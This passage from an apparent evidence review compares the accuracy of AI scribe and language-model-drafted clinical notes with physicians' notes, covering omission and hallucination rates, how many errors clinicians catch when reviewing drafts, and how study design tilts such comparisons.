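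The 20% hallucination rate in the physicians' notes supports the argument from human error, because even specialists with a recording and a transcript wrote statements that raters considered unsupported. Some of those statements may have been reasonable clinical inferences. But the same raters found more unsupported statements in the AI notes, so even this favourable comparison doesn't support the claim that AI is "no worse" on hallucinations. Suki's staff deserve credit for publishing that result, although they describe the notes' quality as "comparable" in the abstract and then conclude in the paper that the physicians' notes outperformed the AI notes overall.

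### AI scribes against human scribes

At the Mayo Clinic, Morey and colleagues compared notes from different emergency visits, 284 with a human scribe and 426 with an AI scribe. Raters scored the notes on the original 45-point PDQI-9. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) identifies the AI product as Abridge.

| Patients | Human scribe | AI scribe | Difference, AI minus human (95% confidence interval) |
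|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 40.59 | 38.22 | −2.37 (−5.43 to 0.70) |
| Children | 42.25 | 40.36 | −1.89 (−3.58 to −0.20) |

The paper's abstract gives the AI score for children as 41.36, which doesn't match the difference of 1.89 it also reports. The table uses 40.36, a figure from teaching slides on the study that matches that difference.

These data don't establish that AI-assisted notes for adults were as good as those written with a human scribe, although the abstract describes the adult scores as similar. The measured gap was larger for adults than for children, but the adult estimate was less precise, so chance could explain the gap. The interval around the adult estimate includes both no difference and a shortfall of more than a tenth of the maximum score.

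Physicians using the AI scribe also wrote most of the text themselves. In children's notes, they contributed 62% of the characters, compared with 27% with a human scribe, and spent 3.5 minutes per patient in the notes section instead of 1.6. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines AI-drafted notes after a clinician has edited them. Morey's study comes close because its notes combined the scribe's text with the physician's, but this means a poor score may reflect the physician's writing as much as the software's.

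The AI and human scribes covered different visits, so their patients may have differed too. Adults made up 64% of the AI visits and 43% of the human scribe visits, so Morey's team analysed adults and children separately, but the visits could still have differed in urgency or complexity. Ziccarello and Peterson add that a two-month pilot with five early adopters probably doesn't capture how physicians improve with practice. If those physicians were already used to working with human scribes, the short pilot favoured the human scribes.

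### Hospital summaries with counted errors

None of these comparisons counted every error in both kinds of note, but studies of hospital discharge summaries have. A discharge summary describes a patient's whole stay, and the language model drafts it from written records rather than speech. These studies therefore test the drafting step, where most of the errors in Anderson's AI notes arose, but not how accurately an AI scribe recognizes speech.

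In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the discharge summary for 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. Blinded reviewers checked each AI narrative and the physician's original against the notes from the stay. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* made a similar comparison for the first senior ward-round records of patients with acute poisoning, using two newer models.

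| Errors per document | Omissions | Inaccuracies | Hallucinations or fabrications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries: physicians | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 1.82 |
| Discharge summaries: GPT-4 Turbo | 1.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 2.91 |
| Ward-round records: physicians | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 1.38 |
| Ward-round records: GPT-5.1 | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| Ward-round records: DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.62 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 2.56 |

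The three models made between 60% and 86% more errors than the physicians, and omissions accounted for about four-fifths of each gap. The models invented facts about as often as the physicians did. Some of the physicians' apparent hallucinations may have been true, because a doctor writing a discharge summary can know things that are not in the notes yet.

Williams's reviewers still gave the model's and physicians' summaries similar overall quality ratings, 3.67 and 3.77 out of 5, and had no significant preference for either. They found the model's summaries less comprehensive but more concise and coherent. Summaries with clearly different error counts can therefore get similar quality scores, which weakens any claim about accuracy based on a PDQI-9 total.

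The reviewers also scored potential harm from 0 to 7. Errors by the model and by physicians had nearly the same average score (1.35 and 1.34), but the model made more errors, and its summaries averaged 0.84 for overall potential harm, compared with 0.36 for the physicians' summaries. Both summary averages are below 1, the score for mild and temporary distress or inconvenience. The model made six errors that could cause permanent harm, and the physicians made five.

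Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. GPT-4o wrote one summary in each pair and a physician wrote the other. Two clinicians from a blinded panel of eight rated each pair. The AI and physician summaries had the same median total score, 14 out of 15, but the AI summaries scored lower on completeness and higher on conciseness.

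The team also asked the clinician reviewers whether they would trust each summary for routine use. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%. That leaves 43 AI summaries and 13 physician summaries that at least one reviewer did not trust, a difference the equal totals don't show.

The models left out more than physicians did here, whereas Palm's AI notes were the more thorough ones. Part of the reason may be that the vendor's prompt in Mehri's study instructed the model to leave out routine or non-critical details. A hospital stay also produces far more text than an outpatient visit, so the model has to discard more of it.

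### What tilts a comparison

| Study | Conditions for human writers | Material for the AI | AI text edited | Raters | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | No patient waiting | Same recordings, some with noise or masks | No | Blinded | Veterans Health Administration | Human notes better |
| Palm and colleagues | No patient waiting | Same recordings, the worst excluded | No | Blinded | Vendor | Human notes slightly better, AI notes preferred |
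| Memon and colleagues | Ordinary clinics | Live visits | No | One project member | Hospital trying the software | AI notes better |
| Morey and colleagues | Ordinary emergency visits | Live visits with other patients | Yes | Blinded | Mayo Clinic | Human scribes better for children, unclear for adults |
| Williams and colleagues | Ordinary hospital work | Notes from the stay | No | Blinded | University hospital | Physicians made fewer errors, quality equal |
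| Mehri and colleagues | Ordinary hospital work | Notes from the stay | No | Blinded | University hospital | Scores equal, physicians trusted more |

Memon's study in Gold Coast clinics is the only one of the six in which AI notes scored higher than human notes, and the only one that used doctors' ordinary outpatient notes. The physicians who wrote the discharge summaries were also at work, and they made fewer errors than the model, so the six studies don't support the conclusion that AI scribes do better than people at work and worse only than people with time to spare. Memon's result also comes from just 18 pairs of notes and one rater, who scored only the AI notes for hallucination and bias, so the study has no human scores for comparison on either measure.

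The source material can favour either the human or the AI notes. People seem to cope much better than software with noisy recordings, so a study with many noisy visits favours people, and one that removes bad recordings favours the software. Anything a clinician noticed but didn't say aloud improves the note, but may lower its score if the raters have only a transcript. Excluding failures also favours the software. Mehri's team left out six cases, about 2% of the eligible letters, in which the system failed to generate a summary, although in practice a physician would have to write those.

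Comparing an unedited AI draft with a finished human note favours the human note to the extent that clinicians' review removes errors from AI drafts. Blinding reduces bias, but raters may still guess the source. In Williams's study, for example, the physicians' summaries used more abbreviations. Sponsors affect the results mainly through choices made before the rating starts, such as which visits to include and who writes the human notes. A vendor has the clearest interest in choices that favour the AI, but a hospital that has already bought the software has that interest too.

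*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) used a more even design, in which ten resident physicians edited both AI and physician drafts under time pressure and eight hospital doctors evaluated the results. A similar test of AI scribes would collect clinicians' ordinary notes and AI drafts from the same recorded visits and allow the same few minutes to edit each. Graders would then count the errors in both by checking them against the recording and a list the clinician made right after the visit of anything they did or observed without mentioning aloud.

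## Dictated notes, and what review removes from a draft

Most of the AI notes in these comparisons were unedited drafts. In practice, a clinician reviews the draft before signing it, so the patient's record should contain fewer errors. The errors clinicians catch take time to correct but don't reach the record. Few researchers have measured what share of errors clinicians catch, and the most detailed measurement comes from dictation.

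### Three versions of 217 notes

Zhou and colleagues counted the errors in every dictated note at each stage of correction. A total of 144 physicians had dictated the notes in 2016 at two American health systems. Two other physicians judged which errors were clinically significant. An error qualified if it could plausibly change how a reader understood the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through something like a billing error.

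| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 96.3% | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 58.1% | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 42.4% | 21 | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists removed 427 of the 468 significant errors, or 91%. Physicians removed 20 of the remaining 41, or 49%. Both are net figures, because an editor can also add mistakes, as when one transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him".

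The 49% may understate how well physicians catch errors, since the errors that reached them were the ones a professional had already missed. But these physicians were also checking their own words, whereas a clinician reviewing an AI draft has to check sentences that software composed, including facts it selected from a long conversation.

Physicians corrected some kinds of error much more often than others. Between the transcriptionist's version and the signed one, medication errors fell from 15 to 6, but diagnosis errors fell only from 21 to 18, and errors in examination findings stayed at 15. One physician dictated oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it.

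Some physicians seem to have barely read the notes they signed. Transcriptionists mark any word they can't make out with a conspicuous blank for the physician to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes (7.4%) still had one. In three, the missing word was clinically significant. Review can also come too late, because colleagues can read a note in the record before it is signed, and one note went unsigned for 146 days.

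Even people whose only task was to find errors missed many of them. Two annotators independently checked a subset of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of the missed errors were minor slips in ordinary words.

The reference standard was the dictation, so an allergy the physician forgot to mention didn't count as an error. Physicians added information to 59 notes before signing and deleted some from 37. Some of those changes may have repaired omissions or false statements in the dictation, but the error count doesn't reflect those repairs. The final rate of 0.3 errors per 100 words therefore isn't a fair baseline for AI notes, because graders of those notes usually penalise missing facts.

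O'Kane and colleagues cite the study's fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference to AI-generated notes. But transcriptionists accounted for most of that fall, from 63.6% to 14.7%, before physicians saw the text, and most AI scribe workflows have no transcriptionist. If physicians had received the raw text and removed 49% of its significant errors, about 240 would have remained instead of 21. They might have done better, because some raw errors were obvious, such as a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry.

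### Dictation without transcriptionists

In many places, a second person no longer checks dictated notes either. Zhou's *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, the final report of a project that ended in 2019, describes front-end dictation as the main method at both health systems by then. In front-end dictation, physicians correct the text themselves.

The evidence on how speech recognition affects accuracy is mixed. Zhou and colleagues cite a comparison of breast imaging reports in which 23% of those made with speech recognition had a major error, compared with 4% of those transcribed by a person. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) cites a study of an emergency department where 71% of notes made with speech recognition had at least one error and 15% had a critical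 one.

In *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition* (Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera, 2018), 35 emergency clinicians in Sydney completed set tasks in a hospital record system, half by voice and half with keyboard and mouse. Excluding typing slips, the researchers counted 137 errors with speech recognition and 26 with keyboard and mouse. Of the speech recognition errors, 43 had the potential for major harm, compared with 9 of the others. The experiment repeated an earlier one, which had found similar counts of 138 and 32 before technicians fixed many faults in the software.

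These tasks included selecting a patient and placing an order by voice, and the team attributed 98 of the speech errors at least partly to the software or its connection to the record system. The results therefore reflect the use of a record system by voice more than the dictation of a paragraph. When ten physicians in Zhou's project wrote up fictional patients by dictating and by typing, they left 30 errors uncorrected in the dictated notes and 57 in the typed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. All 26 of the uncorrected errors caused by the speech software involved non-medical words. Some of these errors can still matter, because the category included pronouns and negations.

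All these experiments used software that is now about a decade old. Newer reviews don't give a single current error rate, because the rate depends so much on the task. Atiku and colleagues cite word error rates from 0.1% in controlled dictation to more than 50% in conversations with several speakers. A physician who dictates speaks alone and expects to be transcribed, while a patient may answer a question about chest pain with "uh-uh". Google's and Amazon's speech recognition got more than 90% of such sounds wrong in evaluations. These figures are easy to confuse. The review's introduction correctly gives 71% as the share of emergency notes with an error, but its results section lists the same number as a word error rate.

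### What doctors miss in AI drafts

The clearest test of how well doctors review AI drafts used replies to patients rather than clinical notes. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit every reply before "sending" it.

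According to epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. The other 5 to 7 did, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. For each error, then, at least four physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the 20 sent at least one reply with an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

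Researchers call this overreliance "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A clinician reviewing an AI scribe's draft has one advantage over these physicians, who were answering fictional patients. The clinician was at the visit and may remember that the patient said the left knee, not the right.

A 2026 randomised trial in a children's emergency department measured what doctors removed from AI drafts in real care (summarised in Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*). The analysis included 117 discharge documents. Clinicians had assembled 59 from standard templates, and a language model had drafted the other 58.

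| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Removed by clinicians | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% |

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so most of them evidently did more than click "approve". They noticed statements that didn't belong but missed plausible misreadings of medical shorthand. Like the editing data from Taylor and colleagues' pilot, this suggests that the amount of editing is a poor measure of accuracy.

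Although doctors missed errors, the researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. That is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-assisted documents, a true rate of up to about 5% could still have produced none. The model also drafted from written records rather than a conversation, so the trial didn't test errors that begin with a misheard word.

Doctors' edits don't always improve a document in ways that other doctors can detect. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, an AI system that interviewed simulated patients and wrote notes for a supervising physician. The physicians often edited the notes, but an independent panel found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans. The panel rated the quality of care, so the edits may have corrected factual errors that the ratings didn't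 capture.

Editing can also add errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts by hand, and changed others by telling the AI what to fix. Instructing the AI took less effort than editing by hand but introduced errors. The same could happen with any AI scribe that lets clinicians revise a note by typing a request, because the model may alter a sentence that the clinician has already checked.

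### Trials of AI scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), the largest randomised trial of AI scribes in this report, compared Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla with usual care over two months among 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. Its main outcome was time spent writing notes, and it did not count errors in them. Relative to usual care, writing time fell by 9.5% with Nabla and did not change significantly with DAX.

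In a survey, physicians in the trial rated how often they encountered clinically significant inaccuracies. The average ratings on a five-point scale were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which correspond to "occasionally". That is hard to turn into a rate, because a physician might use the word for one note in ten or one in a hundred. Physicians also reported one mild adverse event across the roughly 15,000 visits in which they used the two products. That count is less reassuring than it looks, because physicians can report only the harm they hear about. As Fox and colleagues point out, nobody audited the notes. The trial therefore can't show whether signed AI notes contained more errors than the notes of physicians working as usual, even though randomisation would have made that comparison unusually fair.

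A smaller trial did score notes, but it compared two AI products. According to Wolfe and Welsh, 18 emergency physicians used both DAX and Abridge, and DAX's notes scored higher on a modified PDQI-9 (39 versus 36.5). Morey's comparison with human scribes also used Abridge, so a hospital with a different AI scribe might have found a different gap between AI and human scribes.

Some mistakes do seem to get past review. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found AI scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses. Such reports do not show how common these mistakes are.

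A human scribe who corrects the AI draft, as at Mass General Brigham, could do some of the work that transcriptionists did for dictation, but would need the recording. Transcriptionists can replay an unclear word. With only the draft, a scribe could fix its style and obvious contradictions but would not know if the patient had mentioned an allergy that the draft left out.

### From draft errors to signed errors

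A simple formula connects the two:

**Errors in the signed note = errors in the draft × share missed + errors added in editing**

The share missed is one minus the catch rate. To find the catch rate that a clinic needs, set the left side equal to the human baseline:

**Catch rate needed = 1 − (baseline errors − errors added) ÷ errors in the draft**

Graders have to count errors in the baseline notes and the AI drafts by the same method, as they did in Williams and colleagues' study of hospital discharge summaries. Reviewers in that study found 2.91 errors per summary in GPT-4 Turbo's unedited drafts and 1.82 in the physicians' own summaries. If editing adds no errors, physicians would have to catch 1 − 1.82 ÷ 2.91, or 37%, of the errors in the drafts to match the error rate of their own summaries. If editing adds one error in every five summaries, they would have to catch 44%.

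Whether 37% is realistic depends on which evidence about review one trusts:

| If reviewers caught errors as often as | Catch rate | Errors left per summary | At or below the physicians' 1.82? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians checking AI-drafted messages | 25–35% | 1.89–2.18 | No |
| Emergency clinicians checking expanded abbreviations | 27% | 2.12 | No |
| Physicians signing dictated notes | 49% | 1.49 | Yes |
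| Emergency clinicians checking unsupported additions | 82% | 0.53 | Yes |
| Transcriptionists | 91% | 0.25 | Yes |

These catch rates come from different documents and different kinds of error, so we can't use the table to predict how any hospital's summaries would turn out. The table shows that review could plausibly reverse the result of a comparison between AI drafts and human notes, but that a clinician's signature alone doesn't guarantee a reversal. The physicians who checked messages would have fallen just short of the baseline, while those who signed dictated notes would have beaten it comfortably.

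A stricter baseline requires much better review. If a hospital could halve its physicians' errors to 0.91 per summary by giving them more time, and used that rate as its baseline, reviewers would have to catch 69% of the errors in the AI drafts. If the baseline were an error-free record, they would have to catch every error and add none.

A single catch rate also hides which kinds of error reviewers need to find. GPT-4 Turbo's drafts had 1.75 omissions per summary and the physicians' summaries had 0.86, so reviewers would have to catch 51% of omissions to match the physicians. They would have to catch 30% of inaccuracies, but they wouldn't need to catch any hallucinations, because the drafts already had slightly fewer than the physicians' summaries. If clinicians mostly notice unsupported additions, as they did in the children's emergency department, they will mostly remove the kind of error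 on which the AI drafts already did about as well as the physicians.

The catch rate may also fall as drafts improve, since a doctor who has seen fifty accurate drafts has less reason to read the next one closely. Suppose a new model halves the errors in a draft discharge summary from 2.91 to about 1.46, and physicians' catch rate drops from 49% to 25% because they trust it more. Errors in the signed summary would then fall from 1.49 to 1.09, a reduction of 27% rather than 50%. The drop in the catch rate is invented, but a clinic that measures review only when the software is new would miss a real one.

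Careful review takes time, which is what the software is meant to save. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that pace, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. A vendor can't fairly claim both the accuracy of notes that clinicians edited for 4.5 minutes and the time saved by skimming them for 30 seconds.

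Software could act as the second reader instead, but so far it is much better at catching wrongly added or altered text than omissions, which leave no text for it to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission (guessing would achieve 50%).

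The team got better results by having the software list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission, named the missing fact, and raised false alarms on 2.7% of notes. If it worked equally well on the discharge summaries and physicians restored every fact it flagged, the drafts would go to ordinary review with about 2.48 errors instead of 2.91. Reviewers would then need to catch 27% of the errors instead of 37% to match the physicians, and 27% is within the range of catch rates among physicians who checked AI-drafted messages.

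A clinic can measure its own catch rate if it keeps the recording, the unedited draft and the signed note for a sample of visits. Graders who don't know which version is which should count the errors in the draft and the signed note, and record separately any that appear only in the signed note. Yesil recommends a similar comparison of drafts with final records. The sample should include notes that clinicians signed at the end of a long day, as well as notes from the first weeks of a pilot, when clinicians are still reviewing carefully.

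## Missing information and false information

The third premise of the argument from human error is that equal error rates mean equal harm to patients. But missing facts and false ones count equally in an error total. Suppose two notes of the same visit each contain eight errors. One omits six facts and misstates two, while the other omits two and misstates six. Which note is more dangerous depends on the facts, on who reads the note next, and on whether anybody catches the mistakes first.

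### When leaving something out is an error

A note shouldn't include every remark from a visit, so leaving one out isn't necessarily a mistake. It is reasonable to count an omission as a mistake if it could lead a later reader to draw a different conclusion or act differently.

By that test, a denied symptom belongs in the note when it helps to rule something out. If a patient with chest pain says she hasn't fainted, the next doctor needs to know that somebody asked, and can't tell if the note omits her answer. The same denial can usually be left out of a note about a sprained ankle. In tests by Draper and colleagues, normal findings were among the details that AI scribes dropped most often, and some of those omissions will have mattered much more than others.

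Leaving out a family worry is harder to judge. A man who has come about his knee might mention that his wife is getting forgetful and he is afraid to leave her alone. This matters if someone proposes an operation and a hospital stay, even though it has nothing to do with his knee. AI scribes in Draper's study left out work stress and fears of dementia or cancer. Michael Weiner and colleagues found that clinicians in the Veterans Affairs visits often left such things out too.

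How much of this to include also depends on the reader's job. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists gave AI notes lower marks for succinctness than physicians did. The researchers suggest that psychologists may care more about the personal detail that a shorter summary loses, though the sample was small.

An allergy that a patient reports during the visit nearly always belongs in the note, and where it appears matters too. When Fox and colleagues corrected a set of clinicians' notes against the transcripts, 32% of the facts they traced appeared in more than one place. But a prescriber who checks only the allergy list will miss an allergy that appears only in the history.

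A clinical note can leave out small talk, and including it can be an error. One physician in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues marked down a draft for mentioning the patient's ability to use a computer. But the same remark might be useful in a note about recovery from a stroke.

Clinicians disagree about omissions even when they review the same list. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that searches AI-written summaries of hospital stays for missing facts. Two clinicians independently reviewed 250 of its suggestions. At least one of them considered 141 to be meaningful omissions, but they agreed on only 71 of those. A hospital that counted omissions that either clinician accepted would report about twice as many as one that required both to agree.

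Written rules can help graders agree on how important a detail is. Fox and colleagues found that two AI models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa rose to 0.66, although the models and the set of details had also changed.

Graders also need a rule for false statements, because a note may contain a sensible inference that nobody said aloud. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which accepting reasonable clinical inferences as supported changed the share of flagged notes by a factor of nearly four.

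### Noticing, interpreting and copying errors

A reviewer can recognise a false statement in a note but has to recall a fact that is missing from it. Biro and colleagues expect this recall to be harder for clinicians who see several more patients before they review the note.

The evidence for this difference is mixed. Fox and colleagues reported that physicians in the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But those physicians had no visit to remember, so the simulation didn't test the recall needed to check a scribe's draft. Reviewers also sometimes fail to recognise false statements, such as the wrongly expanded abbreviations in the children's emergency department.

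Clinicians do fill gaps in real drafts. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, they added 18,140 words to 248 AI notes and deleted 2,274. Some of the added text was probably examination findings that the clinicians hadn't said aloud and knew would be missing. The word counts don't show how many omissions the clinicians overlooked.

A reader who wasn't at the visit can't fill gaps in the note from memory, and may take an omission to mean that nothing was wrong. One simulated patient in the test by Anderson and colleagues had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and was lethargic. Product D's note left out the lethargy, while the free product's note described the patient as alert. A doctor could reach the same wrong conclusion from either note, but a careful doctor might still check after reading product D's note and would have no reason to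 check after reading that the patient was alert.

A false statement can also spread when clinicians copy old text into new notes, and repetition can make it look better established. A missing fact can stay missing just as long if each new note starts from the previous one. Patients can often report an omitted symptom or allergy again at the next visit, but a clinician can't re-examine them as they were on the day of the original visit.

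### Which errors people and software make

| Notes | Written by | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by actors posing as patients (Saul Weiner's team) | Physicians | 72% (455 of 636) |
| Surgical ward rounds (Treloar and colleagues) | Interns | 88% (569 of 643) |
| Mock British consultations (Fox and colleagues) | Clinicians | 56% (574 of 1,030) |
| Simulated outpatient visits (Anderson and colleagues) | Five AI scribes | 76% |
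| Simulated primary care visits (Draper and colleagues) | Seven AI scribes | 84% |
| British and American consultations (Fox and colleagues) | Three AI scribes | 23% |

Omissions were the most common error in all three sets of human notes, so a high share of omissions doesn't distinguish AI notes from human ones. A critic who objects to AI notes for that reason should object to most human notes too.

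The percentages are less reliable than that pattern. Treloar's team checked whether each point in the conversation had reached the note, so it would have missed anything in the note that nobody had discussed, which makes the 88% too high. Saul Weiner's team may have counted some examinations done in silence as false, which would make the 72% too low. The 23% comes from a panel of AI models that rejected nearly all the omissions put to it.

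Studies in which the same graders assessed both physicians and models suggest that omissions make up a larger share of the models' errors. In the studies of discharge summaries and of ward-round records for poisoned patients, omissions were just under half of the physicians' errors and 60% to 63% of the models'. Those models worked from written records, so an AI scribe working from speech might make a different mix of errors.

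People and software may differ more in the kind of false statement they make. The typical false statement by a person, as Berdahl and colleagues observed, describes an examination that never took place, usually of a body part unrelated to the complaint. AI scribes also invent or substitute facts. One scribe in Draper's test recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker, and four of the seven products added a diagnosis the clinician hadn't proposed to the note of a prostate consultation. Anderson and colleagues found made-up test results and comments on a patient's memory.

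Template text is fairly predictable, and experienced readers may know to discount it. An invented diagnosis or a substituted drug can appear anywhere in the note and could lead to unnecessary treatment. However, a finding falsely recorded as normal can also do harm, by persuading the next doctor to stop looking for a problem.

The two patterns overlap, though. Interns on the ward rounds also substituted facts. One wrote that a referral was for a procedure on Wednesday when the surgeon had said Monday. Another listed a procedure as planned for that day although the patient had already had it. AI scribes also record examinations that never happened. In one telephone consultation tested by Fox and colleagues, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The AI note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. To find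 out how much the patterns differ, graders would have to sort human and AI errors into the same categories.

### Comparing false statements alone

Doctors tend to rate a false statement as more serious than an omission, so it is tempting to leave omissions out of the comparison. The closest match among the separate studies is between Anderson's AI scribes and the interns in Treloar's ward-round study:

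| Notes | Missing or wrong | Wrong | Wrong or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four commercial AI scribes, key elements | 16.7–23.3% | 0.9–1.9% | 3.5–5.4% |
| Free AI scribe, key elements | 46.1% | 6.9% | 12.0% |
| Interns, major discussion points | 32.4% | 4.1% | No separate count |

The interns' error rate is 1.4 to 1.9 times that of the commercial products when omissions are counted, and about two to five times when they are not. The free product does worse than the interns either way.

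But the commercial products' advantage on false statements depends on how graders treat partly correct entries. Anderson's team graded these separately, while Treloar's team had to mark them as correct, incorrect or missing. If partly correct entries count as incorrect, the commercial products' rates are 3.5% to 5.4%, a range that includes the interns' 4.1%.

The denominators match only roughly for other reasons too. A key element is a single fact, whereas a discussion point is an exchange, such as a question and its answer, and may contain several facts the intern could get wrong. The interns' figure also covers only points of major importance. The interns were writing on a ward round, while the AI scribes were processing recordings in a quiet room. Neither denominator includes entirely invented statements.

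Excluding omissions also favors notes that include less, because a blank note contains no false statements. Dividing the number of errors by the number of points recorded removes most of that advantage. Of the 882 major points the interns recorded, 50 (5.7%) were wrong. The equivalent rates for the four commercial products are 1.1% to 2.3%, again without the partly correct entries.

The software does less well when the same graders judge both kinds of document. In the studies of discharge summaries and of records for poisoned patients, the language models made 60% to 86% more errors than the physicians. Excluding omissions, they made 21% to 34% more. In the vendor's comparison by Palm and colleagues, raters also found hallucinations in more AI notes than physicians' notes. These comparisons are better evidence than the match between AI scribes and interns, and they do not support the claim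 that AI notes contain fewer false statements than physicians' notes.

### Adding video

Some omissions occur because the software never received the information. Menz and colleagues tested how many of these omissions a camera could prevent. Ten clinical pharmacists in Australia wore smart glasses while taking medication histories from simulated patients, who had their medicine packages with them. The team used 10 recordings to refine its instructions to Google's Gemini model and 100 to test the model, which processed each test recording once with video and once with sound alone.

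| Result for 2,160 data points | Video and sound | Sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,114 (98%) | 1,750 (81%) |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |
| Commissions | 36 | 52 |

The largest improvement was for the strength and form of each medicine, which the model got right 97% of the time with video and 28% without. These details are printed on the package, and people often don't read them aloud.

Video cut omissions by 97%. Commissions fell by 31%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Commissions therefore made up 78% of the errors with video (36 of 46), compared with 13% with sound alone. Several involved products that are easy to confuse. For example, the model recorded a capsule of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin, and a 145 mg strength as 160 mg. A tool that eliminates most omissions can therefore leave a reviewer with fewer errors, but a higher proportion that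 look like correct entries.

The size of the improvement partly reflects how the test was set up. The team refined its instructions only for the video version, so the sound-only version might have done better with instructions of its own. The labels were new, the lighting was good, and every patient had the packages at hand. A camera would add less in an ordinary consultation with no medicine boxes in view.

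The form also made omissions easier to notice. Each item had a fixed field, and when the model omitted an available fact, it marked that field as missing, so the reviewer could see the gap. The team could fill all ten gaps from the saved images and transcript. An ordinary prose note does not mark what is missing. However, the software may also fill a fixed field with a false answer, as it did when it recorded the prawn allergy as "nil known".

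### Longer notes and fewer omissions

A longer note has room for more facts, so a vendor could try to reduce omissions by making its notes longer. In Anderson's test, the free product wrote the shortest notes, averaging 271 words, and omitted the most key elements (34.1%). But among the four commercial products, the one with the shortest notes omitted the least:

| Commercial product | Average words per note | Key elements omitted |
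|---|---|---|
| A | 446 | 13.3% |
| B | 491 | 17.9% |
| D | 495 | 18.7% |
| C | 516 | 17.3% |

Draper and colleagues also found no significant link between a note's length and its number of errors. Each product tended to write notes of about the same length whatever the visit, so it had to compress longer conversations more. For example, a headache consultation of about 5 minutes and a diarrhoea consultation of about 11 minutes produced notes of similar length. Longer notes don't necessarily contain more facts either. One product's 534-word note about a skin rash contained much repetition.

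AI scribes don't always make notes longer in practice. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, the average progress note grew 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, after clinicians started using the software. But in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes written with an AI scribe were 690 characters shorter after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and clinicians. These differences in length don't show whether the notes became more or less complete.

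A clinician has good reason to prefer a draft that includes too much, because extra text is visible and takes seconds to delete, while someone has to remember a missing fact to add it. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analysed clinicians' discussions on Reddit, where one contributor preferred removing extra information to overlooking something important. But if the clinician doesn't delete the extra text, every later reader has to search through it, and each additional sentence could be false.

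The clearest example of this problem comes from notes that doctors wrote themselves. When the Michigan hospital studied by Yadav and colleagues moved from paper to electronic records, the total error rate for examination findings fell only from 45.6% to 42.0%, but omissions fell from 90% to 42% of errors. A clinic that tracked only the total would have seen a slight improvement and missed a more than fivefold rise in false findings.

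In the Gold Coast comparison by Memon and colleagues, the AI notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate than the human notes. This could be a much milder version of the same trade-off between missing and false information, although the difference in accuracy is too small to tell. Evaluators can check for it by reporting omissions, false statements and word count separately for AI and human notes.

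## Weighting errors by severity

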